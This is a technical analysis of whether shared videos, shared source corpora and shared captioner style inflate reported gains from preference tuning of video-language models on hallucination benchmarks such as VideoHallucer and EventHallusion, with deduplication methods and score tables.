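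Huang and colleagues do not name the splits they tested on, so it is unclear how close the overlap was. Researchers normally report these scores on the test splits. If Huang and colleagues did so, and the question sets divide the videos as the original collections do, no clip should be in both training and testing. The training and test clips would then share only a source corpus, unless clips from the same upload ended up in different splits. If they tested on the validation splits, the training pairs and test questions came from the same pool of clips, and some of the answers could be the same too.

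The data are public, so other researchers could settle this by comparing video identifiers, provided they also had the list of test items.

The scores give some indirect evidence, because TGIF is not one of the 14 sources.

| Test | Corpus in VistaDPO-7k? | Video-LLaVA, before → after | Gain | PLLaVA, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | Yes | 71.8 → 85.3 | 13.5 | 76.6 → 86.4 | 9.8 |
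| MSR-VTT-QA | Yes | 59.0 → 76.9 | 17.9 | 62.0 → 80.2 | 18.2 |
| ActivityNet-QA | Yes | 45.3 → 55.0 | 9.7 | 56.3 → 59.1 | 2.8 |
| TGIF-QA | No | 48.4 → 74.1 | 25.7 | 77.5 → 84.3 | 6.8 |

If shared videos were the main cause of the gains, the gains should be smallest on TGIF-QA. Video-LLaVA gained the most on TGIF-QA. PLLaVA gained the most on MSR-VTT-QA, whose corpus may also have contributed the most pairs, but it gained less on ActivityNet-QA than on TGIF-QA. The models also started from very different TGIF-QA scores, and the tests differ in difficulty. These results make it unlikely that overlap explains all of the gains, but they can't show how much it contributed on MSR-VTT-QA.

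LLaVA-Hound's pairs are another reason to doubt a simple link between overlap and higher scores. Tuning on them lowered both models' scores on ActivityNet-QA, the only one of the four tests that shares a corpus with the pairs, and raised their scores on the other three.

VistaDPO also improved Video-LLaVA's accuracy on EventHallusion, where overlap with a public dataset is least likely. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 67.2% on the yes/no questions and from 7.6% to 12.1% on the descriptions. Unless some videos were reposted, source overlap is a poor explanation for the improvement. Style overlap could still explain part of it, for instance if tuning made the model better at the question format.

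### Data quality or shared videos

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues kept plain DPO as the training method and changed only the preference set. They tuned Video-LLaVA on each set and tested it on VideoHallucer:

| Version of Video-LLaVA | Basic questions (%) | Hallucinated questions (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| Plain DPO, LLaVA-Hound's pairs | 83.4 | 43.0 | 29.5 |
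| Plain DPO, VistaDPO-7k | 95.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Full VistaDPO method, VistaDPO-7k | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 |

Replacing LLaVA-Hound's pairs with VistaDPO-7k raised the score from 29.5 to 38.1. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to VistaDPO-7k's richer, higher-quality data. This is plausible because people checked VistaDPO-7k, while LLaVA-Hound's labels depended on captions with known errors.

However, the two sets also differ in their videos, question types, size and method of obtaining rejected replies. VistaDPO-7k shares two more corpora with VideoHallucer, YouCook2 and (through NExT-QA) VidOR, so source overlap is a possible alternative explanation.

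A third possibility is that LLaVA-Hound's pairs did some harm. Training on them lowered the model's score on the basic questions by almost 12 points, while VistaDPO-7k left that score nearly unchanged. Because VideoHallucer scores questions in pairs, part of VistaDPO-7k's 8.6-point advantage may come from avoiding this loss. As in Kulkarni and Fazli's comparison, the replies came from a different model, which may be part of the reason.

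A difference in the available videos can't explain the further rise from 38.1 to 54.3, because both versions trained on VistaDPO-7k. The full method could still benefit more from any overlap, because it also trains on particular segments and objects in the videos.

VideoHallucer's category scores would help show whether shared corpora caused the 8.6-point difference, but Huang and colleagues do not report them for this experiment. If familiarity with ActivityNet videos alone were the cause, the two versions would have to differ by 43 points on the temporal category, which counts for a fifth of the total. If familiarity with instructional videos were the cause, they would have to differ by about 29 points on those videos. Gaps that large would be easy to spot. An even improvement across all five categories, including semantic detail, would be evidence against shared corpora as the cause.

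Huang and colleagues also reversed the videos in the temporal category and changed the answers to match. The untuned model and the one tuned on LLaVA-Hound's pairs did much worse on the reversed videos, while the full VistaDPO model did only slightly worse. A model that was recalling the original order of events should have done badly on this test, so the result is evidence against that kind of recall. It is weaker evidence for questions about which of two events lasts longer, because reversing a video does not change the answer. The result also applies to the full method, not the version with plain DPO.

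To rule out source overlap as an explanation for the 8.6 points, researchers would first need to compare both preference sets with VideoHallucer by original upload, not by file name. In Wang and colleagues' published data, the Waldorf salad clip is called JWcAs8biQFU_848. The first eleven characters look like a YouTube identifier, and the number after them would prevent an exact match with another clip from the same upload. To find re-uploads, researchers would have to compare the footage itself.

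Researchers would then need to remove every match from both preference sets and repeat the tuning. This would make VideoHallucer source-disjoint from the preference data, meaning that the two shared no underlying video, even under different file names or clip boundaries. Removing pairs also makes a set smaller, so a fair comparison would include versions with the same number of randomly chosen pairs removed. If the 8.6-point difference remained, shared videos in the preference sets could not be the cause.

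Testing for familiarity with a corpus would require another experiment, and the most direct one would be to write new preference pairs for LLaVA-Hound's videos using the VistaDPO-7k procedure. The two versions would then share the same videos and differ only in their questions, replies and checking. A similar improvement would support the claim about quality.

### Overlap inherited from earlier training

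A preference set with no test videos can still improve a model that was trained on those videos earlier. Before preference tuning, a video-language model is usually instruction-tuned, learning to reproduce answers to questions about many videos. Its visual encoder may also have been trained on public footage.

The "before" score already reflects this training, but subtracting it removes only the part of the advantage that stays constant. Let $p$ be the share of test questions about videos the model saw in earlier training. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be its accuracy on the other questions before and after preference tuning, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ its accuracy on the questions about familiar videos. The gain is

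$$G = (1-p)(a_1-a_0) + p(b_1-b_0).$$

If tuning raises accuracy by the same amount in both groups, the gain equals that amount regardless of the earlier overlap. The overlap can affect the gain when tuning changes accuracy by different amounts in the two groups.

Suppose that 10% of the questions are about familiar videos. The model answers 80% of these correctly before tuning and 95% after, perhaps because tuning makes it more likely to give an answer it had already learned. Its accuracy on the other questions stays at 50%. The total score rises 1.5 points, from 53% to 54.5%, even though the model has not improved on new videos.

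Overlap can also make the measured gain smaller than the improvement on new videos. If a tenth of the test questions are familiar, the model might already answer 95% of those correctly and be unable to improve on them. If its accuracy on the other questions rises from 50% to 60%, the measured gain is 9 points, while the improvement on new videos is 10.

Subtracting the earlier score also doesn't correct for overlap that the preference set itself introduces. It is less effective when researchers compare different starting models, because each has its own training history.

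Sarkar and Etemad note that the preference pairs used for RRPO overlap with the instruction data of the models they tuned, most for VideoChat2, less for LongVU and least for LLaVA-Video. They don't give amounts. This overlap is between two stages of training, not between training and test data. They present the improvement in all three models as a sign that the method works in varied settings, even when it reuses instruction data.

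The VideoHallucer scores below are for versions tuned with 16 frames per video:

| Model | Overlap with its instruction data | Before | After DPO | After RRPO | RRPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | Most | 23.1 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 9.8 |
| LongVU | In between | 39.2 | 40.9 | 44.0 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-Video | Least | 50.0 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 5.7 |

Gains did not consistently increase with overlap. VideoChat2's result fits that trend, but LongVU had more overlap than LLaVA-Video and gained less. VideoChat2 also started with the lowest score, so it had the most room to improve. RRPO removed about 13% of VideoChat2's errors and 11% of LLaVA-Video's, a much smaller difference than the one between their gains of 9.8 and 5.7 points. With DPO instead of RRPO, VideoChat2's score fell by a point, while the other two models improved.

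It isn't clear whether this kind of overlap should increase or reduce the gain. VideoChat2 had already learned from many of the same videos and answers, so it might have had less to learn from the pairs, or the repetition might have strengthened what it had learned. Comparing the three models can't isolate the effect of overlap, because they also differ in architecture and in the number of frames they use, and each trained on pairs made from its own mistakes.

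The effect of dataset size is slightly better evidence. LLaVA-Video scored 53.7 on VideoHallucer with 5,000 pairs and 55.7 with 20,000, so a quarter of the pairs produced about two-thirds of the gain from tuning. If the gain came from particular videos that were also in the test, a random quarter of the pairs should have contained about a quarter of those videos and produced a similarly small share of the gain. The result fits better with the model learning something it can get from many different pairs, which could be greater care with the footage or familiarity with a corpus or question format.

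To measure the effect of reused instruction data, researchers could divide a model's preference pairs into two equal groups, one with videos from its instruction data and the other with videos new to the model. They could then tune a separate copy of the model on each group and test both copies on videos that neither had seen at any stage.

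## How shared videos are found, and what audits have shown

Researchers must identify shared videos before they can remove them from a preference set or score them separately. They can compare file names, upload identifiers from platforms such as YouTube, the time ranges of clips, or the footage itself. Comparing footage finds the most copies but takes by far the most computation.

### Names, identifiers and time ranges

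Comparing file names takes minutes and doesn't require the videos themselves. A script strips the folder and extension from each name and looks for names that occur in both the training set and the evaluation set. This finds a copied file only if nobody renamed it. Video-MME, a general benchmark, numbers its videos, so a YouTube video from a training set would probably have a different name in Video-MME. In *NexSight*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore converted Video-MME's numbers to the original identifiers before comparing the benchmark with their training data.

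File names can also match by accident, because two unrelated collections can each have a file called 0001.mp4. In *PREM*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated files with the same name as different videos if they had verified that the sources were independent.

Identifiers are more reliable. YouTube gives every upload an eleven-character code, and many datasets include it in their file names, as VideoHallucer seems to do. For example, a preference set might contain tGaAAI3aAUs_10791.mp4 (an invented name), while the test clip is VideoHallucer's tGaAAI3aAUs_10787.mp4. Comparing the whole names would find no match, but comparing the first eleven characters would show that both clips come from the same upload.

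The rule for extracting the code has to suit each dataset. ActivityNet filenames usually start with "v_", so taking the first eleven characters of v_tGaAAI3aAUs.mp4 gives v_tGaAAI3aA instead of the correct code, tGaAAI3aAUs. Cutting the name at the first underscore can also fail, since codes can contain underscores. Converting names to lower case is risky because two codes can differ only in their capitals. Xie and colleagues kept the capitals when they compared identifiers.

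The table shows how each comparison would treat some possible training files.

| Training file | What it contains | Whole name | YouTube code | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tGaAAI3aAUs_10787.mp4 | The test clip | Match | Match | Match |
| tGaAAI3aAUs_10791.mp4 | Another clip from the same upload | No match | Match | Match only if the shots look alike |
| v_tGaAAI3aAUs.mp4 | The whole upload | No match | Match, after dropping "v_" | Match |
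| 00412.mp4 | The test clip with a new number | No match | Match only with a list of original codes | Match |
| A file with a different code | A re-upload of the video | No match | No match | Usually a match |

Comparing codes takes little work beyond tracing each dataset's naming system. Its main weakness is that many videos have no code. *MDMMT* (Dzabraev, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2021) combined eight datasets to train a model that searches for videos by text description. Only four had YouTube codes, and those four supplied about 27,000 of the 429,000 clips, or 6%. The rest included film scenes, animated GIFs and short videos from Twitter.

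Once a researcher has matched a training clip and a test clip to the same video, time ranges help show how much footage they share. If the training clip runs from 0:20 to 0:50 and the test clip from 0:40 to 1:10, they share ten seconds. If the ranges don't overlap, the model has trained on the same video but not the same moment. A filter that removed only overlapping ranges would leave such clips in the training set. The comparison also needs timestamps, which file names often lack. The 10787 in the VideoHallucer name is more likely to be a running number than a time in seconds, which would put the clip three hours into the video.

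### Comparing the footage

Dzabraev and colleagues used YouTube codes first and then compared frames to find the remaining copies. They took one frame per second from each video. An image-recognition network turned every frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. For each pair of a test video and a training video, they looked for the four-second stretches that matched best:

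$$S(q,g)=\max_{a,b}\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\cos\left(q_{a+k},\,g_{b+k}\right)$$

Here $q_a$ is the embedding of the test video's frame at second $a$, and $g_b$ is that of the training video's frame at second $b$. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they are less alike. Averaging over four seconds makes chance matches less likely. If two videos happen to share one similar frame, the four cosines might be 0.95, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.35, which average 0.45, while a re-upload might score 0.95 in all four seconds.

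Some high scores are false alarms, because black frames between scenes look the same in every video, and so do the title screens that some channels put at the start or end. Dzabraev and colleagues gave less weight to frames where one colour filled more than 70% of the picture. They also collected several hundred title screens and ignored any frame that closely resembled one.

People then had to check more than 100,000 of the highest-scoring pairs. This was a tiny share of the total, since even 3,000 test clips and 100,000 training clips make 300 million pairs.

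To estimate how many copies they had missed, Dzabraev and colleagues made altered copies of their own videos, cropping the picture and shifting the start by up to a second. They calculated how far down the ranking people would have to look to find a given share of these copies. They had found matches in HowTo100M, a very large collection of instructional videos, for 177 of the roughly 3,000 test clips in MSR-VTT, and estimated the true number at about 300. The estimate may be too low, because real re-uploads can differ more than these altered copies did, for example by having added captions or a mirrored picture.

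Dzabraev and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a duplicate. They removed matches that were the same footage with a different logo or brightness, and also those that showed the same person doing the same thing against the same background in different clothes. When they found a match with a film scene, they removed every scene from that film, so matches for just six MSR-VTT test clips led them to remove 2,744 training clips.

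Their results also show that official splits are not fully separate. They found counterparts in ActivityNet's training split for 127 segments from its validation videos, or about 2.5%. VideoHallucer's 165 temporal videos come from the validation split, so at the same rate about four of them would have a counterpart in the training split. A preference set that used only training videos could therefore still share a few with VideoHallucer, although those four would determine only about half a point of the overall score.

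Kinetics-700 overlapped more with ActivityNet. Dzabraev and colleagues found matches for 456 ActivityNet validation segments and estimated the true number at 500 to 600, about 10% of the total. RRPO's preference set includes Kinetics-700 videos, so it has a second possible link to VideoHallucer that a list of dataset names would not reveal. The link is probably weak, because RRPO's 21,000 to 25,000 samples can cover only a small part of Kinetics-700.

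### How much cleaning changed the scores

Dzabraev and colleagues also retrained an earlier search model, MMT, after each stage of cleaning, using three splits of MSR-VTT. The official split keeps all clips from one upload in the same set. Later researchers made the other two, 1k-A and 1k-B, by drawing new test sets at random from the official test clips, which put clips from the same upload in both the training and test sets.

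| MSR-VTT split | No cleaning | After removing matching YouTube codes | After also removing visual matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 31.1 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| 1k-A | 54.8 | 50.7 | 49.4 |
| 1k-B | 51.1 | 46.1 | 46.4 |

Removing training clips with matching codes lowered the score by 4 to 5 points on the random splits, 1k-A and 1k-B, but did not lower it on the official split. Removing visual matches as well, which was done only for the official split, changed the score by about a point or less. Part of the drop could come from less training data. The 1k-A and 1k-B scores may still be too high because their visual matches were not removed.

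The comparison suggests that other clips from the same upload can matter more than re-uploads because there are more of them. Checking whole file names would miss most of these clips.

### Three recent training sets

In *From Plausible to Grounded*, Quan, Shi and colleagues (2026) found no matching file names between their 1,891 training videos and 8,193 videos in six benchmarks, including two of the main hallucination benchmarks, VideoHallucer and EventHallusion. A larger pool of 2,757 videos had no matches either. They used reinforcement learning, not DPO, to make Qwen3-VL and other models describe videos more accurately. The training videos came from TemporalBench, whose short captions cover videos from ActivityNet, Charades, COIN, EgoExo4D, Movie Description and Oops.

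This check rules out training on a test file under its own name. Quan and colleagues conclude that direct reuse of test clips can't explain their gains, which goes a little too far, because the check would miss a renamed test clip, another clip from the same upload, or a re-upload. They also count 1,072 VideoHallucer videos, more than the 948 that Wang and colleagues report. One possible reason is that the benchmark lists some videos under more than one name.

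How much overlap matters depends on the benchmark. VideoHallucer and the training pool both draw on ActivityNet and COIN, so they may contain different clips from the same uploads. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model gained only 1.1 points on VideoHallucer, from 55.7 to 56.8. Each temporal video determines about 0.12 points of the score, so about nine familiar videos could account for the whole gain if the model went from failing every question about them to passing them all.

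On EventHallusion, the same model rose from 66.8 to 73.4. If this is accuracy on the 409 yes/no questions, the gain is about 27 questions. Re-uploads are the main concern here, because Oops collects videos of accidents and failed actions and could contain a clip like EventHallusion's paddle-board fall. However, when Quan and colleagues trained on the same videos without one of the three parts of their reward, the score was only 69.9, so having seen the footage can't explain the whole gain.

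Zhong and colleagues ran a broader check. They trained a memory module for long videos on 6,430 videos from LLaVA-Video-178K, after removing any video that matched one of six benchmarks by YouTube code, by the benchmark's own identifier, or by the identifiers of two other collections, Ego4D and Charades. Comparing codes should find another clip from the same upload, but it would not find a re-upload, and they do not describe comparing footage. Their statement that no overlap remains applies only to the identifiers they compared. They also don't report how many videos they removed, which would have shown how common overlap was in the original collection. None of the six benchmarks was designed to test hallucination.

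PaMi-VDPO took its videos from the same two sources, TemporalBench and LLaVA-Video-178K, which between them include videos from ActivityNet, COIN, YouCook2 and NExT-QA. Like the other preference sets, it therefore probably shares source corpora with both VideoHallucer and VidHalluc. Quan and colleagues' result makes it less likely that the TemporalBench part contains VideoHallucer files under the same names.

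*AVC-DPO* is the only one of these three projects that trained on preference pairs. Its test benchmark was VDC, a set of detailed captions. The developers do not report how they matched VDC's videos against ShareGPT4Video or how many they removed. If they compared only file names, other clips from the same uploads could remain.

Two datasets can also contain footage from the same collections even after shared videos are removed. The developers do not discuss whether this is true of ShareGPT4Video and VDC, and settling it would require comparing their lists of sources. If they do share collections, familiarity with that kind of footage could explain part of the rise in average accuracy from 43.9% to 51.1%.

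### Did shared videos produce the gain?

Xie and colleagues measured the gain on shared and unshared videos separately. They used supervised training to teach Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base to reproduce the answers and search steps in 5,938 examples from 789 source videos. They then tested it on the 300 videos in Video-MME's longest category, with three questions about each. The training data included 100 of these videos, but with different questions.

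After training, the model answered 74 more questions correctly. Of these, 56 were about videos outside the training data, or three-quarters of the gain. But those videos also supplied two-thirds of the questions, so comparing rates per question is fairer.

| Video-MME videos | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Gain (points) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 300 | 173 (57.7%) | 191 (63.7%) | 6.0 | 14% |
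| Not in the training data | 600 | 304 (50.7%) | 360 (60.0%) | 9.3 | 19% |
| All | 900 | 477 (53.0%) | 551 (61.2%) | 8.2 | 17% |

The gain was smaller on the shared videos than on the others. If the gain had been the same, the shared videos would have contributed 28 extra correct answers instead of 18. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 100 shared videos. But there is no sign that overlap raised the reported gain, which would increase from 8.2 to 9.3 points if the shared videos were left out.

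Much of the gain seems to come from the model finishing more of its answers. Before training, it gave a valid answer to only 729 of the 900 questions, because it often ran out of time or wrote too much. Afterwards it gave 849. Accuracy among valid answers hardly changed, from 65.4% to 64.9%, though the extra questions may have been harder, so the model could still have become better at understanding videos. Having seen a video before would not necessarily help the model finish its answers, and such a large improvement in reliability could make any effect of familiarity hard to detect.

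There are other reasons for caution in applying the result to preference tuning. Models in preference tuning have usually had instruction training already, so they probably have fewer missing answers to recover. Video length also matters. Xie and colleagues' own benchmark uses 108 of the long Video-MME videos, which average 41 minutes. Training on a question about one moment in such a long video may help little with a test question about another. Preference sets often use short clips, and a single caption can cover most of what happens in a short clip.

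The training questions may also be closer to the test questions, as in VistaDPO-7k. MMT's training captions came from the same dataset as its test queries, which may partly explain why its score fell so much when Dzabraev and colleagues removed clips that came from shared uploads. In Xie and colleagues' study, a model improved mainly on videos outside its training data even though a third of the test videos were shared, but overlap might do more harm with short clips and similar questions.

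### When the training data are secret

All of these checks need a list of the training data, which some developers don't publish. El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the declared training datasets of 33 video embedding models also appeared among the 23 tasks in the *MVEB* benchmark. These models turn videos into embeddings for search and classification, and most do not write replies.

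- For 7 models (21%), the developers had not disclosed which datasets they used, so no check was possible.
- For 15 models (45%), at least one training dataset also appeared in the benchmark. In the worst cases this affected 8 of the 23 tasks.
- For 11 models (33%), the declared datasets had no overlap with the tasks.

Comparing dataset names is cruder than comparing file names. It counts a model as overlapping even if its developers trained only on a dataset's training split and the benchmark uses the test split. It can also miss shared videos when two datasets have different names, as with NExT-QA and VidOR. Many of these embedding models are adapted from an existing language model, so a declared list may leave out the data used to train that earlier model.

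These percentages don't apply directly to preference tuning, where developers usually name the sources of their preference sets. The starting model's training data are more likely to be undisclosed. The seven undisclosed models include Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, both from the developer of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Kulkarni and Fazli tuned Qwen2.5-VL for VideoPASTA, and Quan and colleagues tuned both models. If the training data for those starting models are also undisclosed, outside researchers can check the videos added during tuning but not the ones used to train the starting model.

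## When the same model writes the training text and the test answers

Removing every shared video from a preference set would still leave style overlap. If the same captioner described both the training and test videos, a model can raise its score by learning what that captioner tends to write, even on footage it has never seen. The model could gain from learning the captioner's omissions and errors, the length and detail of its text, or the form of the questions.

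### How a shared captioner can raise a score

Suppose the bicycle-repair clip also shows a dog asleep by the fence, but the caption doesn't mention it. In a recipe like LLaVA-Hound's, the model generates several answers to a question about what is happening in the yard. One is "A man repairs a bicycle while a dog sleeps by the fence", and another is "A man repairs a bicycle in a yard". The judge sees only the caption, so it treats the dog as made up and gives the first answer a 2 and the second a 4. The first answer is accurate and more complete, but it becomes the rejected answer in the pair, and DPO makes it less likely relative to the second.

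The test uses a different video, in which a woman paints a door while a dog sits on the step. The same captioner writes the reference text and leaves out this dog too. Before tuning, the model mentions the dog and the judge marks the reply wrong. After tuning, the model mentions only the woman and the door, and the judge marks the reply right. If this happened on 8 of 100 questions, the score would rise by 8 points. The model would have learned to skip what this captioner skips, but it would not be inventing any less, because both dogs were in the videos.

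Errors can have the same effect. If a model learned to add plausible sounds, like the truck engine that GPT-4V described from still images, its answers would agree with any reference answer that contained the same kind of guess.

A captioner also tends to produce descriptions of a certain length and level of detail. If LLaVA-Hound's completeness criterion favours longer replies in training, a test with the same criterion will favour them too. Longer descriptions can also score better on EventHallusion's mixed videos because they have more chances to mention the rare event. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues wrote a stricter prompt that rejects descriptions containing unrelated events, but it applies to the ordinary videos with misleading questions, and none of the 302 descriptions that Cai and colleagues count towards the score are of those videos.

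The form of the questions matters most when a test accepts only certain replies. In VidHalluc, Li and colleagues ask for answers about scene changes in a fixed template, a yes or no followed by the two locations. A model trained to fill in templates will lose fewer points to badly formed answers. On yes/no questions, a model can also take the cruder shortcut of learning which answer is usually right in tests of this kind.

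### LLaVA-Hound's own tests

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark in which overlap could arise by all three routes. They wrote new questions and answers from detailed GPT-4V captions to replace the one-word answers of existing tests. ChatGPT graded the replies, and a score of at least 3 out of 5 counted as correct, the same cutoff as for chosen replies in training.

| Test videos | Corpus used in training? | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Gain (points) |
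|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | Yes | 66.62 | 76.62 | 10.0 |
| VIDAL | Yes | 60.50 | 70.06 | 9.6 |
| WebVid | Yes | 71.07 | 79.82 | 8.8 |
| **Mean of the three** | | **66.1** | **75.5** | **9.4** |
| MSVD | No | 66.99 | 73.64 | 6.7 |
| MSR-VTT | No | 57.82 | 68.29 | 10.5 |
| TGIF | No | 66.13 | 74.00 | 7.9 |
| Something-Something v2 | No | 35.07 | 48.89 | 13.8 |
| **Mean of the four** | | **56.5** | **66.2** | **9.7** |

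The gain from DPO was 9.4 points on the training corpora and 9.7 on the others, so familiarity with the training corpora was probably not its main cause. Familiarity may still have contributed, because DPO removed 28% of the errors on the training corpora and 22% on the others, and without Something-Something v2 the mean gain on the others would be 8.3 points.

The comparison can't reveal anything about the captioner or the judge, because they were the same in both groups. Let $r$ be the real improvement, $s$ the part of the gain that comes from the shared captioner and judge, and $f$ the part that comes from familiar sources. In the simplest case, where $r$ and $s$ are the same in both groups,

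$$G_{\text{training corpora}} = r+s+f, \qquad G_{\text{other corpora}} = r+s.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only $f$, which is about −0.3 points. The table would look the same whether $s$ were 0 or 9.

Zhang and colleagues call the second group "out-of-domain". The label means that the datasets have different names from the training corpora, not that anyone checked them for shared videos. For instance, MSR-VTT and VIDAL both contain YouTube videos, so they could share some.

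The comparison does seem able to detect when familiarity with a corpus affects scores. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on the 900,000 captions and then only on questions about images. It matched the usual pre-DPO model on the training corpora, at 66.0% against 66.1%, but scored 49.3% against 56.5% on the other four datasets. Training on captions from a corpus apparently made up for the missing video questions, but only on that corpus. DPO did not produce a similar gap between the training corpora and the other datasets.

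### Same videos, different answers

The new tests covered the same benchmark videos as some older tests, so it is possible to see what happens when only the text changes. The table averages results for MSVD, MSR-VTT and TGIF, with the same version of ChatGPT grading both kinds of test. (The 8.1-point gain quoted for LLaVA-Hound elsewhere comes from a different version.)

| Model | Older tests, one-word answers (%) | New tests, answers from GPT-4V captions (%) |
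|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 71.0 | 34.4 |
| LLaVA-Hound before DPO | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaVA-Hound after DPO | 82.0 | 72.0 |

Before any preference tuning, LLaVA-Hound led Video-LLaVA by about 4 points on the older tests and 29 points on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large lead on their new tests to training on captions, partly because replacing their video questions with VideoChatGPT's changed the average on the training corpora by only 0.2 points. But their questions followed VideoChatGPT's method, so the swap may not have changed the format much.

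Training on 900,000 GPT-4V captions could have taught LLaVA-Hound to notice more, or to write what GPT-4V would write. The older tests, with their one-word answers, can't measure detail, so some of the extra 25 points may be real ability that they missed. Still, we would expect the lead to grow sevenfold on the same videos if the model had learned the habits of GPT-4V, which also wrote the captions behind the test.

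DPO added 8.3 points on the new tests and 7.2 on the older ones, whose reference answers didn't come from GPT-4V. If GPT-4V's habits explained most of the gain, the difference should have been much larger than about a point. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of tests have different scoring rules and the older set left less room to improve. But it suggests that style overlap with the captioner raised scores mostly before preference tuning began, which the DPO gain doesn't measure. ChatGPT graded both sets, so the judge could still account for much of the gain on either.

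The average grades also rose much less than the accuracy. On MSVD, accuracy rose by 6.7 points while the average grade went from 3.09 to 3.12. If ChatGPT gave whole-number grades, raising 6.7% of the replies from 2 to 3 would alone have added 0.07 to the average, so other replies must have received lower grades than before. TGIF shows the same pattern. Tuning on pairs split at a grade of 3 seems to have moved replies across that threshold without improving replies much in general.

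### The same recipe on outside benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Hound's DPO on benchmarks whose text did not come from GPT-4V captions of this kind. They were promoting a competing method, VistaDPO, so they had little reason to look for settings that suited LLaVA-Hound.

| Test | Video-LLaVA | With LLaVA-Hound's DPO | PLLaVA | With LLaVA-Hound's DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer, both questions correct | 17.8 | 29.5 | 38.1 | 36.2 |
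| VideoHallucer, basic questions | 95.1 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 69.3 |
| VideoHallucer, hallucinated questions | 20.3 | 43.0 | 55.5 | 58.1 |
| EventHallusion, yes/no | 45.9 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 45.7 |
| EventHallusion, descriptions | 7.6 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 45.3 | 40.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |

The ActivityNet results differ most from LLaVA-Hound's own tests. In those tests, whose questions came from GPT-4V captions, accuracy on ActivityNet videos rose by 10 points. On ActivityNet-QA, which dates from 2019, accuracy fell by 4.4 points with Video-LLaVA and 1.6 points with PLLaVA.

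But the Video-LLaVA figures may not measure preference tuning alone. This row's MSVD, MSR-VTT and TGIF scores (80.7, 70.2 and 61.4) are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for the finished LLaVA-Hound. Huang and colleagues may therefore have tested that model, or copied some of its scores, instead of applying DPO to Video-LLaVA. LLaVA-Hound was also trained on the captions and the video questions, so the rise from 17.8 to 29.5 would include their effects. PLLaVA is probably the cleaner comparison, and its VideoHallucer score fell.

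There is no sign that tuning produced richer descriptions. On a captioning test that scores replies for detail, Video-LLaVA fell from 2.9 to 2.7 and PLLaVA from 2.9 to 2.8. Huang and colleagues also write that LLaVA-Hound's DPO made EventHallusion descriptions less accurate, but both models improve in their table.

### Did the model learn to answer "no"?

The rise on VideoHallucer's hallucinated questions and the fall on its basic questions could both come from a model that answers "no" more often. VideoHallucer's three scores are enough to work out how the models answered each pair of questions. Video-LLaVA got 95.1% of the basic questions right but both questions right in only 17.8% of pairs, so it must have answered "yes" to both in 77.3% of pairs.

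| Model | Both right (%) | "Yes" to both (%) | "No" to both (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 17.8 | 77.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| With LLaVA-Hound's DPO | 29.5 | 53.9 | 13.5 | 3.1 |
| PLLaVA | 38.1 | 37.0 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| With LLaVA-Hound's DPO | 36.2 | 33.1 | 21.9 | 8.8 |

Both models moved towards answering "no". For Video-LLaVA, the share of pairs with two "yes" answers fell by 23.4 points. About half of that share shifted to correct pairs, and nearly all the rest to pairs with two "no" answers. The model still said "yes" too often, but the excess of its share of "yes" answers over the correct share fell from 37 points to 20. *HallusionBench* (2023), a benchmark for models that take images, calls this measure the yes percentage difference.

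Signal detection theory can separate a change in willingness to say "yes" from a change in the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Let $H$ be the share of true claims the model accepts and $F$ the share of false claims it accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is higher when the model distinguishes true from false more reliably. The criterion $c$ is higher when it needs more evidence before saying "yes".

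For Video-LLaVA, $H$ fell from 0.951 to 0.834 and $F$ from 0.797 to 0.570, so $d'$ went from 0.82 to 0.79 while $c$ rose from −1.24 to −0.57. PLLaVA's $d'$ fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The calculation pools five kinds of question and assumes normally distributed evidence, so small differences mean little. Still, an 11.7-point improvement on VideoHallucer came with no visible improvement in telling true claims from false ones. The measure can detect such an improvement, since $d'$ reaches about 2.5 when Video-LLaVA is tuned with VistaDPO.

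The change still has some value. The share of false claims that Video-LLaVA accepted fell from 80% to 57%, a real reduction in one kind of hallucination. The share of true claims it rejected also rose, from 5% to 17%.

EventHallusion gives less protection against this kind of shift because it scores each question separately, unlike VideoHallucer and *ELV-Halluc* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination in longer videos. A model that always answered "no" would get every misleading question right. The group sizes below are calculated from the published percentages.

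| EventHallusion group | Yes/no questions | Usual correct answer | Video-LLaVA, before → after | PLLaVA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common events, misleading questions | 102 | No | 41.2 → 63.7 | 81.4 → 83.3 |
| Rare events throughout | 114 | Mostly no | 30.7 → 35.9 | 45.6 → 47.4 |
| Common and rare events mixed | 193 | Yes, if asked whether anything unexpected happened | 57.5 → 15.5 | 58.5 → 24.9 |

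Some questions in the mixed group ask whether an event went on for the entire video, and others ask whether an accident or anything else unexpected happened. Every video in the group contains something unusual, so "yes" should be the right answer to the second kind. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 15.5% must come from a consistent error. If the tuned model rejected false claims here as often as in the misleading group, "no" could be the right answer to at most about a quarter of the mixed group's questions.

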